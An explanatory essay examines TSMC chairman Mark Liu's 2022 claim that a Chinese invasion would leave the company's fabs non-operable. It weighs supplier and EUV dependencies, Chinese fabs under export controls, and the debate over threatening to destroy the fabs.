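# Mark Liu's 2022 claim that TSMC's factories would not work after a Chinese invasion

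## What did Mark Liu say, and what was he answering?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Its factories, called fabs, are mostly in Taiwan, an island that China claims as its own. In a CNN interview broadcast on 31 July 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable" because they cannot run without constant contact with foreign suppliers. Newspapers and trade sites around the world reported the remark that August, and journalists were still quoting it two years later in articles about how a war would affect Taiwan's chip industry.

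### TSMC and the dispute over Taiwan

The dispute goes back to 1949, when Mao Zedong's Communists won the Chinese civil war and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan. Beijing still regards the island as Chinese territory and reserves the right to take it by force. Taiwan's government, now democratic, considers the island already independent, though not widely recognized as such. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for Taiwan.

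Morris Chang, an engineer who had made his name at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987, after Taiwan's government asked him to lead its chip industry. Most chip companies then designed and made their own chips, but TSMC would be a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Chris Miller of Tufts University, speaking in CNN's *Taiwan, Unfinished Business, A Fareed Zakaria Special* (2024), compared Chang to Gutenberg, who printed books that other people wrote. The model did well. TSMC had nearly three quarters of the market among companies that do only foundry work, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Liu became chairman in June 2018, with C.C. Wei as chief executive, according to TVBS News' *How TSMC went global?*, and retired in June 2024.

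Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip supply depends on what counts as advanced. The usual figure is over 90 percent of the most advanced chips, which DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* repeated in April 2026. The concentration is, if anything, greater for AI. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI survey. The share is lower under a looser definition. The Taipei research firm TrendForce counted everything from the 16/14-nanometre generation onward (smaller numbers mean newer, finer chips) and found that Taiwan had 68 percent of world capacity in 2023, as Semiconductor Digest reported.

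Taiwan's share will probably shrink too. TSMC's Arizona plant was still under construction when Liu spoke in 2022. The company's newest American expansion began operating in 2025, and by July 2026 TSMC had raised its planned U.S. investment to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). SemiMedia reported that TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55 percent of advanced output by 2030.

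The finest chips also depend on imported EUV lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Each machine is about the size of a city bus, costs more than 200 million euros and needs regular servicing and updates, according to the Taipei Times (2024). TSMC has bought more of them than any other chipmaker.

### A shield or a prize

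Many people in Taiwan think of TSMC as protection. According to this argument, known as the silicon shield, the world, China included, needs Taiwanese chips so badly that nobody would dare interrupt the supply. Joseph Wu, then Taiwan's foreign minister, told CNN that TSMC would be a deterrent against aggression. Strategists would call this deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an attack by threatening the attacker with harm even if the attack succeeds. The other main kind, deterrence by denial, means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for instance with sea mines and anti-ship missiles.

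But TSMC's importance to everybody also makes it worth seizing. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Beijing research group that China's economic planning agency oversees, gave a speech on relations with the United States on 30 May 2022 (the date is from Business Insider). Chen said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan, and "we must seize TSMC". The nationalist news site Guancha posted the speech on 7 June, and The Japan Times (2022) and others reported it the same day. In a longer version of the report, AJOT's *Top economist urges China to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions*, Chen also complained that TSMC was hurrying to move production to six new American factories. TSMC had announced one, and declined to comment on the speech.

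Chen does not set policy, and the scenario was odd because, as AJOT pointed out, the West had imposed its harsh sanctions on Russia only after Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, someone close to China's planners had now said publicly that the fabs were a reason to take Taiwan.

By late July, a more immediate worry was that Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, might stop in Taiwan on the tour of Asia she was beginning. Beijing had threatened forceful measures if she did. The itinerary her office released on the morning of the broadcast did not include Taiwan, but she landed there two days later. The war in Ukraine was five months old, and people kept asking whether Taiwan would be invaded next.

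Liu had faced a similar question in December 2021, when Pat Gelsinger, then head of the American chipmaker Intel, told a conference that Taiwan was "not a stable place" and that Washington should pay for more chipmaking at home. According to the Taipei Times (2021), Liu replied that probably not many people believed this. Gelsinger was seeking subsidies, while Liu needed to reassure customers. He still did in July 2022, and near the end of the CNN interview he said he hoped the world would not discriminate against Taiwan for being close to China. Few people knew more about how TSMC's fabs ran or had a stronger interest in persuading Beijing that they were not worth seizing.

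### Liu's two answers

The fullest record of the interview is CNN's rush transcript, *Interview with Former Joint Chiefs Chairman Admiral Mike Mullen* (2022), named after the programme's other main guest. The host, Fareed Zakaria, first asked what an invasion would do to Taiwan and its economy. Liu replied that war has no winners. He said that chips were critical to Taiwan's economy but would probably not be the most important concern in a war, because an invasion would destroy the international order and change the whole geopolitical landscape.

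Zakaria then asked whether TSMC's place in China's supply chain endangered Taiwan or protected it. People talk about a "TSMC shield", he said, but Beijing could equally decide that it needed total control of such a valuable asset.

Liu first addressed whether TSMC would be a prize for an invader. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, because trying to do so would "render TSMC's factory non-operable". He said that keeping a fab running took everybody's effort, and that so sophisticated a plant depends in real time on the outside world, including Europe, Japan and the United States, for everything from chemicals to software that diagnoses faults.

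Liu then said that China accounted for about 10 percent of TSMC's business, all of it from consumer products and none from military buyers, and that if the Chinese needed TSMC, that was "not a bad thing". When Zakaria asked why, Liu said that an interruption would cause great economic turmoil on both sides. China's supply of its most advanced components would suddenly disappear, he said, so "people will think twice on this".

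These two answers could each be true without the other, though reports of the interview tend to combine them. If the engineering claim about the factories is right, a captured fab is useless to China however much it needs the chips. The claim about the Chinese economy depends only on a stoppage, so it would hold even if Chinese engineers could get the fabs running again a year later. The two also discourage an attack in different ways. Turmoil in China would be a punishment for invading, which is the ordinary silicon shield argument. A fab that doesn't work removes part of the reward, which matters a great deal to an invader who came for the chips (roughly Chen's plan) and less to one who wants the island for other reasons.

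The 10 percent figure is the share of TSMC's business that came from China, so it is roughly what TSMC would lose. The Korean reporter Jeong, in *TSMC Chairman*, misread it as a measure of how much China depends on TSMC. CNN later gave a far higher figure for China's dependence, 70 percent of China's chips in 2020, but cited no source.

Sources differ slightly on Liu's wording, but the differences don't change his claim. CNN's transcript has him saying that a fab depends on "real time correction with the outside world". Press reports, including those from the Taipei Times and NBC Bay Area, have "connection", which makes better sense, and CNN warns that its transcript may not be final. Some reports also have "not operable" instead of "non-operable".

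Two later exchanges bear on the claim. Explaining how closely TSMC works with its partners, Liu said that during the pandemic its engineers had worn augmented-reality lenses to work with engineers in the Netherlands and California, which gives some idea of what he meant by "real time." At the end, Zakaria summarized that the Taiwanese economy rests on global collaboration and trust, so the Chinese would find "they've taken over nothing if they come in." Liu answered, "Correct. Yes, I do believe so." That statement goes well beyond chip factories, but the words were Zakaria's and Liu only agreed to them.

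### What Liu left open

Liu did not say how soon production would stop or how long it would stay stopped. His words fit both a fab that fails within hours and one that runs for months on stored supplies. "No longer" sounds permanent, but when Zakaria asked why nobody else could make the chips that TSMC makes, Liu replied, "Well, they can, just a few years later." If rivals who start from behind need only a few years, an occupier who already held the buildings and machines could probably restart production eventually.

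Liu also did not say whether anyone would disable the fabs on purpose. He said an invader would render the factory non-operable by invading, and he mentioned no sabotage by TSMC or order from Washington. Contact with suppliers can break because ships and aircraft cannot get through, or because foreign companies and governments refuse to help an occupier, and Liu did not distinguish between these. The difference matters to Beijing because a government can reverse a refusal, and might do so in return for concessions.

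Taken literally, "non-operable" means that a fab would produce no usable chips. A seized fab might instead produce fewer or worse chips, or keep making today's chips but be unable to move on to better ones. Liu's reasons support these weaker claims at least as well as the strong one, and he offered no figures and no example of a fab that had lost its suppliers. His list of what a fab needs also leaves out TSMC's own staff. In CNN's 2024 programme, the political scientist Minxin Pei called the idea of seizing TSMC "total nonsense" because its engineers could refuse to work.

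### How others took it up

The next day, Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, told reporters that Liu was correct, because an invasion would cut the world off from Taiwan's chips and cause serious economic problems, the Taipei Times reported. Her reported comments support what Liu said about economic damage but did not address whether China could run a captured fab.

Press reports added some things Liu had not said. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Chairman Tells Reporter, “Nobody Can Control TSMC by Force”* took him to mean that the factories would "quickly stop functioning" if foreign partners withdrew, though the site added the word "quickly". Thubron, in *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*, presented Liu's answer in the context of Chen's call to seize the company. That is a fair reading of Zakaria's question, although neither Zakaria nor Liu mentioned Chen.

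Others connected Liu with a proposal by two American academics, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, published in a US Army journal in late 2021, to threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs so that China would have less reason to invade. eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman* described Liu as "re-visiting" this idea, and Hetzner (2022), in *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, wrote that he "indirectly agreed" with it. The transcript supports neither description. If anything, Liu's claim counts against the proposal, because there is little point in threatening to destroy factories that would stop working anyway.

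Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, made that argument openly in October 2022, when legislators asked him about reports of American contingency plans for TSMC. According to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*, he told them that a captured TSMC would be useless without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. China might get hold of the golden hen, he said, but it would lay no golden eggs. Unlike Liu, Chen added that the United States and other countries would be able to choke off production, which makes the stoppage at least partly their choice.

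TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave a different reason in the same month. Asked what would happen if China's priority were to nationalise the company, he said that in a war "everything will be destroyed", according to CBS News' *The persistent threat of China invading Taiwan*. Such destruction would also leave China without working fabs, but it has nothing to do with suppliers.

In May 2024 the Taipei Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invaded. The article presented Liu's words as a hint at this and dated the interview to September 2023, although the quotation is nearly word for word what CNN had broadcast in July 2022. TSMC declined to comment. Liu gave a long interview to Business Today that spring, shortly before he retired. In the version TVBS News carried, he said TSMC had to make its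 products "irresistible" to the whole world, including mainland China, and asked why anyone would need Taiwan if it were not ahead. He repeated his economic argument from 2022 but not the claim about captured factories.

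## Would a captured fab stop working, and how soon?

Liu's "non-operable" could mean stopped (no usable chips), degraded (fewer or worse chips) or frozen (today's chips but no better ones). Being frozen would matter little in the first year but a great deal by the fifth. The outcome for an occupier would depend on which foreign supplies disappeared.

A fab builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and use light to copy the design from a plate called a mask into the resist. Other machines etch away whatever the resist doesn't protect, and inspection machines look for defects. Each wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. If any step becomes impossible, the whole line stops, and if a step gets slower or less accurate, the fab makes fewer good chips.

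### Materials and chemicals

In CNN's transcript, Liu's list of foreign dependencies includes materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". Photoresist is probably the best example of the chemicals. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, supply most of the resist that fabs have approved for mass production with EUV. Lam Research and Dongjin Semichem are working on alternatives, but Lam is American and Dongjin is South Korean, so neither would be a safe supplier for Beijing.

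China couldn't quickly switch to a resist of its own. A resist has to print fine detail, react to little light and leave smooth edges, and improving one of these tends to make another worse. It also must not give off molecules that dirty the machine's optics. A fab therefore tests a new resist at length, together with the printing machine and the steps around it, before using it in production. EUV production would stop when the stock of approved resist ran out. How soon that would happen depends heavily on the size of TSMC's stocks, for which Liu gave no figure.

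Mask blanks, the nearly flawless plates from which masks are made, come from two or three companies in the world, including Japan's Hoya and AGC. Losing that supply would hurt the fab more slowly. It could keep printing chips already in production until their masks wore out, but it couldn't make masks for new chips.

Gilli and colleagues argue that to copy an EUV machine and the materials that go with it, China would have to develop a whole set that works together. An occupier of TSMC would have an easier job, because the fab's machines and recipes already work together. But it would still have to match new chemicals to foreign machines without help from the machines' makers.

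### Machines and spare parts

Unless somebody had destroyed the machines, the occupier's problem would be keeping them running. ASML makes the lithography machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the machines that coat wafers with EUV resist and develop it. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching machines, and KLA, also American, leads in measurement and inspection. American companies held a majority of the market in deposition, etching and process control around the start of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*.

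The EUV machines look like the weakest point. They need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg in an article republished by TechCentral. "Quickly" could mean days or months. Even if ASML wanted to help an occupier, it could not supply all these parts alone. It reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine in-house, according to *Key Takeaways for "Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography"* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

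The German laser maker TRUMPF, one of the outside suppliers, works with ASML to keep spare parts in stock. TRUMPF says it trains ASML's staff to do more than 95 percent of service jobs on its lasers themselves, and offers telephone support within 30 minutes for the hard ones. So people can learn most of the routine work, which somewhat weakens Liu's claim. But the remaining few percent of jobs still require a call to Germany, and one unsolved fault can keep a machine down.

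Gilli and colleagues say there is no current alternative to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for making chips at five nanometres and below. Without them, an occupier could perhaps fall back on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has used these to make seven-nanometre chips by printing several patterns on the same layer, though the method is expensive and produces more defective chips. A TSMC fab would need a lot of re-engineering before it could do the same, and it would then work less well than it did before.

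China could more easily replace the fab's other equipment. Chinese deposition and etching machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, though they may be slower and China could not immediately build enough to replace a whole fleet. Parts for DUV machines are also easier to replace. Their lasers wear out and usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, but China's Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply substitutes. Unauthorised copies of parts are also widely traded. Losing Applied Materials and Lam would therefore probably degrade a captured fab for a while. Losing KLA might do the same, since a fab with worse inspection would catch fewer of its mistakes.

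### Software and diagnosis

An EUV machine needs engineers to calibrate and adjust it continuously, as well as software updates from ASML. Much of the skill in finding faults isn't written down. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who felt a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

The toolmaker may also know things about the machines that the fab's staff don't. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in lithography, writes in *Lithography War* that ASML's scanners produce data that even the chipmakers running them cannot see, and that ASML uses it to improve its designs. If this is right, even TSMC's own staff would lack some of the information they needed to find a fault.

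Before production starts, engineers also use optical proximity correction, software that alters the pattern on the mask to compensate for the way light blurs and distorts very small patterns. An ASML executive, Yu Cao, testified in court that a chip made without it "doesn't work", according to a news article on CSET's website. Masks already in the fab have these corrections built in, so losing the software would mainly hinder new designs.

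### Power

Liu didn't mention electricity, though a fab without it stops at once. Taiwan imports most of its energy by sea. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief who had called Taiwan unstable in 2021, warned that a blockade could cut the power and that a stopped fab usually needs at least about 90 days to return to normal (何, 2026, *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險 經濟部：半導體供應鏈具高度韌性*). Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning, pointing out that fabs had recovered quickly after several big earthquakes (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*).

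Fabs have restarted after earthquakes, but foreign suppliers were free to send parts and people then, and they probably wouldn't be after an invasion. The 90-day figure also depends on a fab being able to get whatever it needs to restart.

The worry about fuel extends beyond China. A week after Gelsinger's warning made the news, the government brought forward its winter oil and gas planning because fighting in the Middle East had spread to the Red Sea, though supplies were stable at the time, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026).

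Still, power is the input an occupier could most easily restore. China has fuel and engineers who know how to run a grid, and it could repair power stations without ASML's cooperation. Fighting or a blockade might cut power and stop every fab on the island within hours, but the outage would more likely cause a long delay than a permanent loss. An American blockade of an occupied Taiwan could make that delay much longer.

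### Engineers and designs

About 10,000 ASML support engineers work in customers' fabs around the world, in twelve-hour shifts that cover day and night. Gilli and colleagues say a new engineer trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. Part of that training takes place at an ASML centre in Taiwan. TSMC's staff can also do some of the work, because ASML offers certain customers contracts that let them handle part of the routine maintenance themselves, according to TechCentral.

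ChinaTalk points out that the engineers ASML and Tokyo Electron employ in mainland China are mostly local people, who would still be there if the companies left and could do the same work for Chinese fabs at better pay. An occupier might hope for the same in Taiwan, where it would also have TSMC's staff. But engineers in Taiwan would be working for a country that had just invaded theirs, which is very different from taking a better offer in Shanghai. Some would leave and some might refuse to work.

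China could send its own engineers instead. Many of them know ASML's DUV machines well, since Chinese fabs run an estimated 350 immersion scanners, the more advanced kind. They would have far less experience with EUV. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, and in June 2026 it denied the US government's suspicion that one had got there anyway (Shilov 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

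Designs would be a smaller problem at first, because an occupier would find masks for Apple's and Nvidia's current products and could in principle keep using them. Those companies would stop sending new designs. China has capable chip designers, notably at Huawei, but they would have to adapt their work to TSMC's processes and get masks made. Until then, the fab would be limited to existing products.

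### How fast would output fall?

As an invented example of how the machines might fail, suppose a captured fab has enough of everything except one foreign part, and that without it 10 percent of the remaining critical machines fail each month. After one month 90 percent still run, after two months 81 percent, and after *n* months 0.9 to the power *n*. That leaves 53 percent after six months and 28 percent after twelve.

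| Months since the parts ran out | Machines still running |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 12 | 28% |

So this fab's output would decline gradually, and it would still make some chips a year after the invasion. Engineers could slow the decline by stripping broken machines for parts. But if the photoresist ran out at the end of the fourth month, the fab would make nothing, even though about 66 percent of its machines would still work. Output declines gradually only as long as no single missing input stops all production, and a captured fab would be short of many inputs at once.

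Nobody knows the real failure rate, and experts disagree even about fabs in mainland China, where there is no war. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would pressure the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all these machines would be inoperable within a year. If 20 percent of the remaining machines failed each month, 7 percent would still work after a year, so these experts must expect a failure rate at least that high.

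ChinaTalk's author doesn't think the fabs would "screech to a halt", because the local engineers would stay and Chinese companies could replace some of the parts. The author is much less confident about lithography, and writes that a failure of ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. The research firm TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* expects that lost maintenance would reduce efficiency, the share of good chips and the use of capacity over time, and that outside repair firms would struggle to fully replace the original suppliers.

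These forecasts are for Chinese fabs that use DUV machines and can stock up on parts beforehand. A captured TSMC fab would depend on the more delicate EUV machines, and it would lose its suppliers in the middle of a war. If "within a year" is a reasonable pessimistic guess for the Chinese fabs, TSMC's most advanced lines would probably stop working sooner.

### Switching the machines off from a distance

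Captured fabs might stop working within a day if Bloomberg's May 2024 report of a way to disable their machines is right. In the full account in TechCentral, two of the unnamed sources said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials, when they met about the threat, that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion.

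TSMC, ASML and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American departments that Bloomberg asked did not respond. ASML also gave no comment to TNW for *Chip wars* (2024), which called it uncertain whether the company has this power. Bloomberg's report is plausible, since four people gave consistent accounts and ASML could easily have denied having the power if it did not. But ASML and the Dutch and American governments have a reason to let Beijing believe the report whether or not it is true.

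Remote disabling would change the timing more than the outcome. EUV machines that would have failed over weeks or months for lack of parts would stop at once. According to Bloomberg, the shutoff applies only to ASML's EUV machines, so the older lines, which make many of the world's ordinary chips, could keep running. Unlike a parts shortage, a remote shutdown also requires someone to order it, and that person could hesitate or be talked out of it.

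### Fabs that have already lost suppliers

Advanced fabs in mainland China have already lost some of the foreign support that Liu said TSMC's factories depend on. US export controls introduced since October 2022 bar Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing machines in these fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, ChinaTalk says. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, ASML may do basic maintenance on its DUV machines but not major upgrades, and others have begun doing some of the work that ASML is not allowed to do.

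In 2023 Huawei released a smartphone to rival the iPhone, with a Chinese-made chip produced with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. The Chinese fabs kept making advanced chips after three of the world's biggest toolmakers stopped supporting them, which is fairly strong evidence against the most literal reading of Liu's claim.

But their situation was much easier than a captured fab's would be. They kept access to ASML and Tokyo Electron, and they kept their own staff, who had built the production lines and had no reason to walk out. They could look for substitutes in peacetime, and they had no EUV machines to maintain. Their experience is better evidence for the "frozen" outcome, because the ban on buying EUV machines has held them back. Tom's Hardware puts China more than a decade behind the market leaders.

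The MATCH Act would be a closer test. In November 2026 the bill was attached to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to @lithos_graphein, and had not become law. The United States was also preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban on ASML's equipment sales to China, possibly including servicing, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). If such a ban takes effect, the Chinese fabs will show how long DUV machines keep working without ASML, but will provide little evidence about EUV machines.

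### China's own machines

An occupier could wait for Chinese industry to build replacements, and for DUV machines the wait may not be very long. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has started producing its own immersion machines and is moving towards limited commercial use. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at only five machines a year, against ASML's 130. SMIC has been testing a machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng and aims to use it in production lines from 2027, but the Financial Times compared it to a model that ASML introduced in 2008, as Tom's Hardware reported.

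A working Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, who studied parts from older machines. The prototype had made no chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*, and James's headline in August 2026 still described a prototype "with no chips".

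In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Fifteen watts is far below what commercial chipmaking needs, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul told Jo that China had also made a stir about a DUV machine a few years ago, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

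Capturing Taiwan might shorten that decade, because China could learn to copy the machines even if they no longer worked. @lithos_graphein makes a similar argument against the MATCH Act, saying that once ASML stops servicing its 350 immersion scanners in China, a Chinese toolmaker will be free to service them, take them apart and collect their data, and will learn to build its own. Gilli and colleagues, however, say that access to a machine would speed up work on individual components but would not teach China how to make a whole machine run reliably, or give it ASML's suppliers.

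Both could be partly right, since @lithos_graphein is writing about DUV machines that Chinese engineers already operate every day, while Gilli and colleagues are writing about EUV. A stopped fab would still be of some use to China, which could study the machines, but that would be a poor substitute for the chips.

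## Should the fabs be destroyed if China invades?

If Liu was right, nobody would need to blow up TSMC's fabs to stop China from using them. But eight months before his CNN interview, two American academics had proposed threatening to do so, and several prominent Americans have since said similar things. They often don't distinguish between two aims: deterring an invasion by making it more damaging to China, and keeping China from getting the fabs if it invades anyway. A secret plan could achieve the second aim, but deterrence requires a public and believable threat.

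### The broken nest

In *Broken Nest* (2021), McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought for it. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. If that is even roughly right, deterrence by denial is failing, and threatening a war between nuclear powers is dangerous and hard to believe. So McKinney and Harris look for punishments that China would suffer even if American forces did not fight.

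The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no eggs can stay whole beneath a broken nest. China would get Taiwan but lose other things its leaders want, such as economic growth and calm at home. McKinney and Harris quote Mao telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not take Taiwan back at that time because it was "not wantable", and they want China's leaders today to conclude the same.

The main threat they propose is to destroy TSMC's fabs. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so they expected the loss of its most important supplier to paralyse its high-tech industries during the war and to hurt for years afterwards. So in 2021 they were thinking more about the chips China bought from TSMC than about the fabs it might capture.

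For the threat to work, Beijing would have to be certain that Taiwan would destroy the fabs. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy them automatically once an invasion was certain. Taiwan's leaders could also announce in advance that they would never let the industry fall into enemy hands, and the United States and its allies could offer chip engineers refuge and plan to evacuate them quickly. McKinney and Harris add other punishments, including American-led sanctions on chip exports to China, Taiwanese missiles aimed at mainland chip plants, a long guerrilla war, and perhaps American consent for Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. In return, Washington would reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence, so that China would not feel it was losing the island by waiting.

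Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron ore mines during the Second World War to help deter Nazi Germany. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it ore for most of the war, which gave it a good reason to leave the mines alone. If the threat worked at all, it worked because Germany could keep getting ore without invading.

McKinney and Harris admit that none of their punishments would be enough alone, and that making Taiwan's threats credible would be a "major challenge". An automatic mechanism would make them more credible, because nobody could back out at the last moment. But it would have to go off at the start of an invasion, before anyone knew whether the invasion would succeed, so Taiwan might destroy its most valuable company and then repel the invasion anyway.

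### What Americans have said since

According to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*, the article was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021. People in Washington took up the idea, and press reports have made some of their statements sound more definite than they were.

On 7 October 2022 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had stepped up its contingency planning for an attack on Taiwan. The planners had considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. In a follow-up article, Bloomberg wrote that some former officials had also urged Washington to tell China it would destroy the fabs, but that there were "no current plans to consider this". Taiwan News nevertheless wrote that the White House plan included destroying them.

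Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, said that November that he didn't think America "would ever allow" China to take the factories intact. He went further in Doha the following March, according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023). He said America and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands", and compared this with Churchill's decision to destroy the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. Asked whether the plants would be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact."

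The fleet comparison makes Semafor's headline a fair guess at what O'Brien meant, but he never said a plan existed. Eleven days later, in Taipei, he softened his position. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) quotes him as saying that the chip industry "isn't going to survive a war with China". This is a prediction rather than a threat, and it is close to what TSMC's founder had told CBS.

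At a Milken Institute conference in May 2023, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, talked of "making it very clear to the Chinese" that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if they invaded. He immediately added that he was just throwing this out as an example of the debate, and that it wasn't necessarily the best strategy. FTV News reported these words in *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023). Taiwan News instead quoted him as saying that the United States "should" make the threat clear, and left out the caveat.

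Michele Flournoy, a former American defence official, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Moulton told her he was not promoting the idea but that policymakers were debating it. According to a user's post on the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts, he also argued that a Chinese takeover of TSMC could hurt the American economy just as badly. A clip without the caveats then went viral on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023) reported Moulton's complaint that the Chinese Communist Party had "selectively clipped" the video.

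Elbridge Colby, a defence strategist, did advocate destroying the fabs. In 2023 he wrote that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision", and in early 2024 that "disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes" (a bare minimum) if China is taking over Taiwan. Data Center Dynamics collected these posts after Trump had picked him to run policy at the Pentagon. He had written them as a private citizen, so they are weak evidence of what the American government would do. Of everything reported in these years, only the discussion of evacuating engineers came from official planning.

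### Taiwan's refusal

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea every time. In October 2022 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that none of the military's war games included evacuating TSMC's engineers. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report, which described American planning. On the same day Chen Ming-tong, the security chief, made his "golden hen" argument and called the talk about TSMC "unrealistic".

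After Moulton's remarks, Chiu said more bluntly that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing facilities in Taiwan. According to another Cofacts post, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said in January 2025 that he would never agree to blowing up TSMC and did not expect Trump to choose a scorched-earth policy. Lin also pointed out that Colby was out of government when he wrote his posts.

Colby argued in 2023 that this attitude is itself dangerous, because if Taiwan won't say that it would destroy TSMC, Beijing will see a lack of resolve and become more likely to invade, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. But a government could be willing to fight and still refuse to wreck its main industry, because it expects to win the war or at least to get the island back eventually.

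The United States could in theory destroy the fabs without Taiwan's consent. Hioe (2023), a Taiwanese commentator, thinks Taiwan's military would be unlikely to allow this, and that America's other allies would trust the United States much less after it had attacked a partner's infrastructure. O'Brien's comparison with the French fleet is a poor one here, because Britain attacked the ships after France had surrendered, whereas American planes might have to bomb Taiwan while Taiwanese soldiers were still defending it.

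### How Beijing uses the idea

Even talking about destroying the fabs may do harm. *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says such talk helps Chinese propagandists, who want Taiwanese people to see their country as an American pawn. In February 2023 Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and in March China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase.

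O'Brien's remarks came soon afterwards. On 21 March President Tsai Ing-wen gave him a medal for his contributions to US-Taiwan relations, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office. China's foreign ministry replied that Taiwan's ruling party had been "selling Taiwan away". Beijing was still using the theme in January 2025, when Chen Binhua of its Taiwan Affairs Office said some Americans saw TSMC as "a piece of meat on the chopping block", to be destroyed if they couldn't have it. Chen was responding to Colby's old posts, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025).

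The Council on Foreign Relations worries that this could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. It offers no polling evidence of such an effect, but the concern is reasonable. A government that asks people to fight for their country will find it awkward to explain why an ally might bomb their best-known company.

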